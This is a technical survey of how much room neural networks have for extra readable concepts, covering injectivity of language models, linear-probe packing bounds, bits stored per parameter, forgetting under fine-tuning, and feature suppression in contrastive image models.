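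Both conditions are likely to hold in experiments with very short codes. Wang and colleagues trained networks to compress images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to between 4.75 and 10 bits each. The training loss combined the error of the reconstructed image with the error of a separate classifier that identified the digit in it. At any given number of bits, lower classification error generally came with higher reconstruction error, while using more bits reduced both. This is unsurprising because ten equally likely digits take 3.3 bits to specify, which is 70% of the shortest code and a third of the longest.

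Even here, some of the measured trade-off comes from the decoder rather than from displacement. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment at 4.75 bits, froze an encoder trained to preserve the digit, and trained new decoders for it. The new decoders reconstructed images about as well as networks trained for reconstruction from the start. The frozen code therefore still contained much information about the image that the original decoder had not used. However, new decoders could not classify digits well from the output of an encoder that had not preserved the digit.

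Two tasks can also conflict when there is no limit on bits. Wang and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which noise corrupts a signal and a filter multiplies the noisy value by a number a. The squared error is lowest at a = 0.67, but a classifier with a fixed threshold makes the fewest mistakes at a = 0.50. Either multiplication can be undone, so neither loses information, and a classifier that could adjust its threshold would do equally well at both settings. The rotated feature that Masip and colleagues describe causes a similar loss in performance.

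### Whether the conditions hold in a trained network

A layer's activations are continuous numbers, and an ordinary network sets no limit on how many bits they carry. In theory, a single real number can encode a text of any length. Hardware does impose a limit, but a high one. If a layer has 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, it has 65,536 bits for every position in the text. That is enough to spell out about 3,800 text fragments from a vocabulary of 128,000, whereas adding a yes-or-no label would need only one bit.

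Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard language models with exact arithmetic keep their whole input. With probability 1, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last position, both when training begins and after any finite number of training steps. The activations depend so smoothly on the weights that, for two given prompts, they coincide either for every choice of weights or only on a set that a random choice has zero probability of hitting. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on the zero-probability set. Since the argument needs little more than a smooth network and a smooth loss, adding a smooth loss term for a concept should not change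 the conclusion.

They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-position activations in any model they tested. In a separate test, they rebuilt prompts exactly from one layer's activations at all positions, even for models whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

If the activations determine the prompt, they also determine every concept that is a function of the prompt. Strictly speaking, then, neither condition for displacement holds for the information a language model keeps about its input, because the model has room for more bits and the concept is already present.

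This does not make the information easy to use. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that many parts of a language model are not invertible on their own, and that the whole model is invertible only in a restricted sense. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovering the input as a problem with one right answer that is hard to compute efficiently. Two prompts can have different activations that are too close for a later layer to distinguish. Suppose the numbers in a layer were independent and Gaussian, and the next layer could recover each only with a mean squared error of one sixteenth of its variance. By the rate-distortion formula, the next layer would receive 2 bits per number, or about 8,200 bits from a layer 4,096 wide. Even then, a yes-or-no concept would account for only one of those bits.

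Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found signs of a limit at this coarser resolution. They compared the direction of each activation with random directions and estimated how much information the closest matches carried about the surrounding text. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with saved checkpoints, information about the text that follows rose early in training. Information about the text so far then fell, and the model moved towards the bottleneck's bound. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family went through the first phase but did not later approach the bound. These findings are compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, because a coarse measure can show a loss even when no two activations coincide.

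The estimates are also limited because they depend on a sample of 10,000 texts, cover runs of at most four text fragments, and use a simplified version of the bound. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that compression in simpler networks can depend on the type of neuron, and that networks can generalise without compression.

They measured how much information the activations carried about which of two answers people preferred. In models from two families, training after the main phase could be used to increase this information, while information about the input text hardly changed. This is mild evidence that the increase didn't displace what the activations carried about the text, although a measure based on short runs of text could miss the loss of a rare skill.

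Whether the second condition holds at the coarse level depends on the concept. A model that predicts text well has to keep information about a passage's language and topic anyway, so requiring it to reveal either would probably take few extra bits. A concept that rarely helps with prediction is more likely to require bits that the model would otherwise use for something else.

A limit on bits does constrain a model when engineers impose one. A language model stores activations, called keys, for the text it has already processed, and *SPECTRA* (2026) compresses the keys of the open model Llama-3.1-8B to save memory. It measures how much each coordinate varies and divides a fixed number of bits by reverse water-filling, so coordinates with little variance get none. If a concept's direction lies along one coordinate, doubling its length quadruples that coordinate's variance, which changes the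 division of bits as much as a weight of 4 would. The concept gains up to one bit, and the other coordinates together lose the same amount. A model's weights can also hold only a limited number of bits, and a small model can reach that limit if it trains on enough facts.

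## How much room one more readable concept takes in a layer

A language model's activations can hold far more bits than a yes-or-no concept needs. But for a probe or a later layer to read the concept with a single weighted sum, the concept also needs a direction in which other features cause little interference. The number of such directions depends on the layer's width, and the mathematics of packing them gives an estimate of how much room one more readable concept takes.

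### Packing features for linear probes

Suppose a layer stores m features with values between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are nonzero on any one input. Garg and colleagues require each feature to have a linear probe that reads its value to within ε on every such input. They prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that, when k is small compared with m, at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the layer's width.

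Nonlinear decoders need fewer dimensions than linear ones. If at most k of m features are active at once, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to rebuild mostly-zero signals from few measurements. For each input, the decoder considers the combinations of feature values that would produce the observed activations and finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

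The k² arises because small overlaps add up. If each feature i has a direction aᵢ of length 1 and the probe uses the same direction, its reading is

aᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

At most k terms in the sum are nonzero, so the error stays below ε if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. Random directions can meet this condition. If each coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the probability of a larger overlap falls quickly with its size. When d = 4k² ln m/ε², at least one set of m such directions keeps every overlap below ε/k.

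The lower bound must also hold for arrangements in which a probe points in a different direction from its feature. Garg and colleagues write the response of every probe to every feature as an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries are close to 1, but the table has rank at most d because every response passes through d dimensions. By an earlier theorem, such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to many subsets of the features to show that if d is too small, some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with those k features active makes that probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

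### The cost of one more feature

The proofs do not determine the exact constant in front of k² log m. If we set it to 1 for scale and use natural logarithms, 100,000 features with 10 active at once need about 1,150 dimensions. One more feature adds about k²/m, or 0.001 of a dimension, so one extra dimension makes room for about 1,000 more features. Doubling the number of features adds about 69 dimensions.

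Raising the number of features active at once takes much more room. By the same formula, going from 10 to 11 adds about 240 dimensions. But a concept that is a single number never needs more than one extra dimension, even if it is active on almost every input, as the formality of a text is. If we add one coordinate to the layer, store only the new concept there, and set that coordinate to zero in all the other features' directions and probes, the other features can be read exactly as before, and the new concept can be read without error however often it is active. One dimension is also the most feature capacity such a concept can have. A concept with several categories can need more, up to one dimension fewer than the number of categories.

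In a layer of fixed width, giving one concept its own dimension leaves one fewer for the other features. With random directions, the guaranteed error is ε = 2k√(ln m/d), so reducing their space from 4,096 dimensions to 4,095 raises it by 0.012%. This is only a rough estimate of displacement, because the best arrangement may have a smaller error than the guarantee at both widths. The limit of one dimension per concept is also less helpful for many concepts at once, because 1,000 concepts could take up about a quarter of the layer.

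### What a readable concept needs beyond being present

When directions overlap, a feature can disappear from the activations, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, a decoder with a ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

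For a concept to be linearly readable, it must do more than be present in the layer. Its probe must respond strongly to the concept's direction and hardly at all to the directions of other features. For those features to remain readable, their probes must also hardly respond to the concept's direction.

The features' own directions may still overlap. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", and (0, 1.25) reads "happy" without interference from "cat". A developer may therefore be able to read a concept by choosing a better probe, without changing the layer. However, both probes have a length of 1.25, so they can magnify noise in the activations. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the features' directions nearly coincide and linear probes can still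 read each one. But if all directions and probes must have a length of 1, different features need nearly perpendicular directions.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe does not reduce the required width much. If such a probe can separate inputs with a feature from those without it, so can a threshold on the original weighted sum. A ReLU helped a great deal in the earlier example of two rare features sharing one number, but that decoder was allowed to fail when both features were active. Garg and colleagues' bound covers every permitted combination.

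### Typical inputs need less room

Requiring every combination of k active features to work takes a wider layer, because in the worst combination all the interference adds up in the same direction. The total can then reach about k/√d, where d is the layer's width, and keeping it below a fixed limit takes a width proportional to k². If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, so the total is around √(k/d) and a width proportional to k is enough.

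Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. If the directions are random and the set of active features is chosen independently of them, then without noise

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough for the readings of all m features to be within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. This formula has an explicit constant, so it gives an actual width. The table applies the different bounds to 100,000 features with 10 active at once.

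| Type of reading | Dimensions | Added by one more feature | Added by doubling the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, constant set to 1 | 92 | 0.0001 | 7 |
| Linear, every combination, constant set to 1 | 1,151 | 0.001 | 69 |
| Linear, every combination, constant from the proof, ε = 0.5 | 18,421 | 0.016 | 1,109 |
| Linear, a given combination with 99% probability, ε = 0.5 | 1,345 | 0.0008 | 55 |

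The total differs by a factor of 200 between the rows, but adding one more feature never takes up more than a fiftieth of a dimension. The stricter rows may still matter for a probe that guards against misuse, since an attacker could search for the rare combinations that the probe misclassifies.

Vompa's assumptions are also unlikely to hold exactly in a language model, where related features occur together and may have related directions. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Far more than 10 features may also be active at once. Templeton and colleagues reported an upper limit of 300 active features out of a million for one of their sparse autoencoders, and for those numbers Vompa's formula gives about 46,000 dimensions. In a layer 4,096 wide, interference would typically be about 0.27 times the strength of a fully active feature. Many readings would still be informative,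 but the layer would be far too narrow for the guarantee to apply.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, make a similar comparison for a million concepts with 100 active. With constants set to 1, they estimate that nonlinear reading needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough only for nonlinear reading. They also ran tests on artificial data in which some combinations of concepts appeared only after training. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right 83% of the time on the new combinations. A nonlinear method that learned the directions from data was right 92% of the time, and one that was given the true directions was right about 97% of the time.

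The difference almost disappeared on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where linear probes averaged 95.6% across eight text-classification datasets and the nonlinear method averaged 95.8%. The datasets held out no combinations of concepts, so they could not test for the failure seen in the artificial data. The results do show that a few ordinary concepts can be easy to read linearly even if a layer could not make all its features readable at once.

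### Storing a concept is cheaper than computing it

The packing bounds take the feature values as given. This doesn't matter if the concept is a weighted sum of features that are already readable, because the same weighted sum of their probes reads the concept without taking extra room. Other concepts require a nonlinear computation. For example, no threshold on a weighted sum of "mentions drug A" and "mentions drug B" can pick out the texts that mention exactly one of the two.

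*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares how many neurons a network needs to store features with how many it needs to compute them. In the main task, a network with both inputs and outputs in superposition computes m′ outputs, each of which is true only when two particular inputs are both true. Storing the outputs can take as few as about log m′ neurons, but computing them takes at least about √(m′ log m′). So a layer with n neurons could store a number of features exponential in n, but compute at most about n²/log n.

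The reason is that the weights have to specify the task. For each output the network computes, they must encode which two inputs to combine. With 100,000 inputs there are about 5 billion possible pairs, so this takes about 32 bits per output. Storing a finished result doesn't require this information. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the width must grow at least roughly with the square root of the number of outputs. Adler and Shavit prove that a similar limit holds even if the network may be wrong on some inputs.

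They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. In the simplest case, each output gets a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in the set. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it becomes active only if both inputs are present. The network reads the output by averaging over the set. The sets overlap, which causes small errors that later steps remove by rounding.

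With the constant in the lower bound set to 1, computing 100,000 outputs takes about 1,070 neurons. One more output adds 0.006 of a neuron. Doubling the number of outputs adds 490 neurons, whereas doubling the number of concepts read linearly adds 69 dimensions. One more simple computation therefore still takes little room. A matrix connecting 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has 16.8 million weights, and even if each held only one bit, specifying one more pair would use 0.0002% of them. But the limit of one dimension applies only to storing the finished concept. Working out whether a statement is honest may take many intermediate results, each of which needs neurons and weights in earlier layers.

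Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute any list of pairs, given the right weights. A network built for one particular list may need less room. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the size of the network grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. Some computed features may need no extra room, since Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks already make every pairwise combination linearly readable with a small error. However, a concept that is readable in this way may play no part in the model's later computation.

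There is some evidence that training can produce networks that share neurons between computations. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, a network trained on squared error computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, a network of the same size computed all 100 functions slightly less accurately, with errors spread almost evenly and outputs somewhat too small. Each function used between 5 and 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions.

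### Concepts that ordinary training makes readable

Predicting text already requires many concepts, so a developer does not always have to add computation for a chosen one. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 such concepts, including parts of speech, types of names and word frequency, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, with no extra loss for any of the concepts.

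At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how readable the concept was and how sensitive the prediction loss was to it. To measure sensitivity, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. They then divided the share of the squared gradient that lay along the probe's directions by the share expected for the same number of random directions. Concept Energy is the logarithm of this ratio minus the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels. A positive value means that the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than expected from the control probe.

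From training step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of the measurements in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. Its first clear peak came before readability rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Fewer concepts show this order when Concept Energy is timed differently. The counts are 8 and 7 using the highest peak, and 4 in each model using the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated.

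Readability and behaviour also improved at different times. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's performance on a verb agreement test improved fastest around step 1,400.

Training a model to make concepts like these more readable may displace nothing, because they already take up space in the model. It can still do harm, though. In about 45% of the curves for individual layers, Concept Energy peaked more than once, sometimes after readability had levelled off. When the loss is sensitive to a concept's directions, stretching them is likely to disturb predictions more than an equally large change in a random direction.

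Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept, and that their probes may also detect properties that merely occur alongside it. Their 12 concepts also help a model predict almost any text, which may not be true of a concept such as "this statement is made up".

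## Small language models trained until they are full

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter can hold only a few bits, so the number of parameters limits the facts and skills a model can learn. The width of a layer is a separate limit, on how the model can represent a single input. Researchers have measured how much a model's parameters can store, and have trained some small models for so long that they seem to be full.

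### How many bits a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, universities and employers. Nothing else helps to predict a random birth date, so a model that gives the right one must have stored it. From how accurately the models answered, the researchers calculated the smallest number of bits each could be storing. Models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

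Random sequences of tokens, the text fragments that a model processes, give higher figures. *How much can language models memorize?* used them to estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens from a list of 2,048. Encoding such a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits if the model has memorised none of it, and fewer if it has memorised it. The difference is the amount the model has stored. They tested larger and larger sets of sequences until the total stored levelled off. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

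The usual estimate is therefore 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in small networks, similar to language models, that memorised random labels.

How much of this capacity goes to useful facts depends on the rest of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. When they added a special marker to the start of each useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2. The marker does not enlarge the model, so most of the original loss was a side effect of training on junk rather than a limit set by the model's size.

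### A small model that cannot hold two languages

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this capacity runs out. They gave a model with 6 million parameters its first, general training (pretraining) on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter. The standard recipe for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation uses about 20. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the model can store 12 to 24 million bits, or at most one bit for every 4,000 tokens of training text.

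In one set of runs, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures of English and Spanish until its loss stopped improving. The model could not reach a low loss on both languages, whatever the share of Spanish.

They then fine-tuned two English models on Spanish, which means that they continued the training on the new text. One had seen 20 tokens per parameter and the other 17,000. To protect the models' English, they used replay, which adds a second term to the training loss:

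total loss = loss on new text + λ × loss on replayed text

The model generated the replayed text itself before fine-tuning, and the second term penalised changes in its output probabilities on that text. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English as it improved at Spanish, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two.

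Further runs varied pretraining length and model size separately. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting in models with 6 million parameters. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small or long-trained models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

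Longer pretraining does not change the budget, so displacement is the same for a 6-million-parameter model after 20 tokens per parameter as after 17,000. The briefly trained model is much further from its best. It can improve at Spanish and keep its English because it has not yet used all its parameters well. In this sense it has spare capacity, which further training in English would also use up.

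Another reason longer pretraining can increase forgetting is that it makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, after training both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This sensitivity might explain some of the forgetting that Marek and colleagues found, and a gentler procedure could avoid that part.

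It cannot explain the runs on mixed English and Spanish, where the training data included both languages throughout. Those runs are therefore the best evidence of a real capacity limit, but they don't prove one, because training may not have found the best way to fit both languages into 6 million parameters.

### How much forgetting replay prevents

When a model has spare capacity, most forgetting can be prevented by replay, which means training on examples of old tasks while learning a new one. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. With replay, using examples it had generated itself, it forgot nothing.

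A larger test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at general text. LoRA, which trains small adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, taught it less mathematics and caused more forgetting. Replay with the penalty and λ = 10 caused the least forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well as replaying real pretraining text. Across models of several sizes, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

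The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on MMLU and two other question-answering tests. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this score, and replay with the penalty prevented almost all the drop. But when they replayed text from another model's training data without the penalty, training the model to predict that text, it forgot more than it did with no replay.

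Forgetting also depends on the size of the training steps. The researchers pretrained 6-million-parameter models to a loss of 3.2 nats per token on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. (A nat is a unit based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Smaller steps in fine-tuning caused less forgetting but took proportionally longer. With replay, the models forgot little even when the steps were large.

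In these comparisons, a better procedure avoided much of the forgetting in the same model, so that much of it was a side effect of the original procedure. A model that is already close to its best at its size must give something up to learn something new, even with a better procedure. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from size and pretraining loss without measuring the stored information.

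### Storing the same content several times

Even a model that looks full may be using its capacity badly. Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* by training models on the same kind of English text in c copies of the vocabulary. The word "apple" has a different token in each copy, and each text uses only one copy. The ideal model would learn English once and connect every copy to it. But the tokens don't show which ones correspond, so a model may instead learn English separately for each copy.

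The researchers trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on 131 billion tokens. At every size, more formats meant slower learning and a higher final loss. A model with 41.9 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight formats as with one. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 0.15 nats per token higher with two formats than with one, 0.31 higher with four and about 0.4 with eight. The eight-format version did worse even though the extra vocabulary raised its total to 73.4 million parameters.

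The gaps in the billion-parameter model were about as large. But that model was trained on only about 130 tokens per parameter, so its higher loss may come from seeing less text in each format rather than from a lack of capacity.

When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens in all the copies the same starting values, and let training change them separately, the models learned as efficiently as those with one format. The researchers also took a finished single-format model, duplicated its vocabulary entries and trained it for another 2% of the original number of steps. It then handled two, four or eight formats without a higher loss. These models were no larger than the ones that had done worse, so the whole gap arose because training from ordinary random starting values failed to find the shared solution.

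How efficiently the model learned English also depended on what the second format contained. A model with 14.7 million parameters learned English as efficiently alongside random noise as it did with English alone, but less efficiently when the second format was Russian or a second copy of English. The model therefore seems to use its capacity for data with patterns to learn, even when noise makes up half of the training data.

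To teach the models that the formats correspond, Howe and Wingate showed them the same text in two formats, one after the other. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but with few formats they still did not share what they had learned about English between formats. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, many such pairs shrank the gap only with eight formats, or with six formats and strong weight decay. An added training term that pushed the activations for matching texts together removed about 84% of the gap with eight formats, 26% with four and none with two. With two formats, the term removed 43% when each text was compared with 16 times as many others.

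A similar problem may occur with real languages. Early in training, models with 87 to 620 million parameters did only slightly better when English and Chinese shared a vocabulary than when each had its own. Some of the conflict between English and Spanish in the study by Marek and colleagues may therefore come from the model storing common content twice.

In a final experiment, a model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people. After training on biographies alone, it recalled 83.8% of the facts in biography form. When the training data also included the facts as questions and answers, recall in biography form fell to 18.8%, or to 51.5% if the two forms had separate vocabularies. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly in every condition that included them.

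Howe and Wingate attribute the drop to competition for limited capacity, but a rough calculation casts doubt on this. A biography like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used contains about 60 bits, so 15,000 of them need less than a million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 70 million bits. If Howe and Wingate's biographies are similar, the model was far from full, and the way it learned probably caused most of the drop.

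### A second copy of a concept for a probe

Neither Marek and colleagues nor Howe and Wingate trained a model to represent a safety concept such as harm or honesty, so applying their results to one is an inference. A developer might train such a concept by adding a probe's error to the training loss. If the model already computes and uses the concept, training can make that representation easier to read, or it can build a second version that only the probe uses.

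A second version of a concept takes up more capacity the more it duplicates. Copying a finished value to a new direction takes at most one dimension and a small number of weights. Learning the concept again from the input could take much more, because the model would also have to store a second copy of whatever the concept depends on. For instance, a detector for made-up statements might need its own record of which facts the model has learned.

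The experiments with two formats show that training can result in such duplication, which can be hard to undo. But the formats shared no tokens, whereas a probe works on the same text and activations as the rest of the model. Training can therefore start from what the model already computes, which resembles the case with matching starting values, where duplication used no extra capacity. A separate copy would also have a drawback unrelated to capacity, because the probe could read that copy correctly while the model's answers depended on the original.

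### How full large models are

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information trained models contain. In its method, a student model generates candidate texts and a teacher model selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting parameters and the list of selections can repeat the training exactly, so the length of that list is an upper limit on the information needed to describe the student. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the limit was near 1 bit per parameter, and it fell as the models grew. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) had found a similar trend with a less rigorous estimate.

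Compared with a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, 1 bit per parameter suggests that such models are at most a quarter to a half full. This inference combines two different kinds of measurement, and it does not cover models trained for much longer. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. That is more than three times the ratio for Marek and colleagues' own 6-million-parameter model, so models trained this long may be close to full.

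Large models also fail to learn some obscure facts, perhaps because they run short of room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This is consistent with a limit on storage, but it does not show that the models are full. Another possible explanation is that small models overwrite what they learn about rare tasks, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* describes. Updates from ordinary text often changed the weights along the direction that mattered for a rare task in a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly did so in a model with a billion.

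A single concept would probably need little of this capacity, even in a full model. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 1.15 million parameters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the adapter stored about 2.3 million bits. If a concept needed that many bits and was stored in the model's existing parameters, it would take up about 0.08% of their capacity at 2 bits per parameter. An adapter adds new parameters, so a concept stored there need not displace anything.

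The loss in a full model could still be hard to notice, because the model may drop its least important features, as the toy network does. *Why Larger Models Learn More* proves a similar rule for a simplified linear network, where the dropped features often belong to rare tasks. If language models behave similarly, a general exam such as MMLU would be unlikely to detect the loss.

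## Image models pushed towards one kind of feature

A network with spare capacity can still fail to learn a feature if learning it would hardly lower the training loss. From 2020 on, researchers saw this in image models, when a single easy feature kept networks from learning others. In 2023, another group deliberately strengthened the features that people use to judge similarity, and compared versions with and without a loss term that protected the rest of the representation.

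### Learning to match two views of an image

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. It makes two altered views of each image, for example by cropping it at random and shifting its colours, and trains the network to pick out the matching view from among views of other images. If z is the representation of one view, z⁺ that of its partner, and z₁, z₂ and so on those of the other images, the loss is

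−log [ exp(s(z,z⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(z,z⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(z,zᵢ)/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way. The loss falls as matching views move together and other views move apart. The number τ is called the temperature, and lowering it makes the most similar wrong candidates count for more.

Any feature helps with this task if the two views share it and other images lack it. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little about the objects. Shifting the colours at random removes this shortcut. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Without the colour shifts, SimCLR's accuracy fell from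 67.9% to 45.7%. Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy with linear probes on the finished network.

This problem is called feature suppression. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) says that a network suppresses a feature if the network's representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. No probe could then predict that value from the representations better than by guessing.

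### Competing features in controlled amounts

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) made three datasets in which they controlled how much a competing feature helped with the matching.

In one experiment, researchers laid copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digit images they used across the dataset. If every photograph has the same digit image, the digit doesn't help SimCLR match two views of the same photograph, but it helps more as the number of different images grows. As that number grew, the digit became easier to identify from SimCLR's representations, while accuracy on the photographed object dropped steeply. A network trained on the object labels kept almost all its accuracy.

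In the second dataset, each image contained two digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. The table gives the accuracy of probes for the small digit.

| Width of the other digit, in pixels | Network trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
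| 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 19.8% | 74.5% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR had learned almost nothing about small digits once the other digit was 70 pixels wide. The lower temperature only delayed the drop. Probes for the other digit were at least 97.7% accurate in every case.

For the third dataset, the researchers added random bits to each image as extra channels alongside its colour channels. The random alterations left these bits unchanged, so both views of an image shared them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the photograph completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size (the number of images compared at once) did not prevent this.

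So few bits are enough because two images in a batch rarely share the same ones. Fifteen bits have 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images there is a 97% chance that no other image shares a given image's bits. A network that reads the bits can find almost every match, and learning about the photograph would barely lower the loss further. Larger batches would help, but Chen and colleagues found that the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of bits. At 30 bits, it would exceed a billion images.

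### Changing which feature the network learns

Robinson and colleagues found that they could control which feature a network learned, but often at the expense of another. They used artificial images in which colour, shape and texture varied independently. Training at a high temperature made colour easy to read from the representation but not shape or texture, and a low temperature did the reverse. Choosing wrong candidates that the network already represented as similar to the right one had the same effect as lowering the temperature.

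They also proved, for a simplified case, why this happens. If all the candidates share a feature, that feature cannot help to pick out the match, and every network that minimises the loss suppresses it. Difficult candidates tend to share the features that the network already uses, so training on them favours new features but no longer rewards the network for keeping the old ones.

The trade-off was avoidable. In a method called implicit feature modification, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the similarity of matching views and added it to the similarity of non-matching views before computing the loss. This made the features already in use less sufficient for the task. They averaged this modified loss with the ordinary one so that training still rewarded those features. Colour, shape and texture all became more readable at all three temperatures they tried, in a network of the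 same size.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) combined each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in a separate channel. With SimCLR, probes identified the digit 98% of the time and the photograph's category 29% of the time. Implicit feature modification lowered accuracy on the photograph's category to 11%, about the same as guessing.

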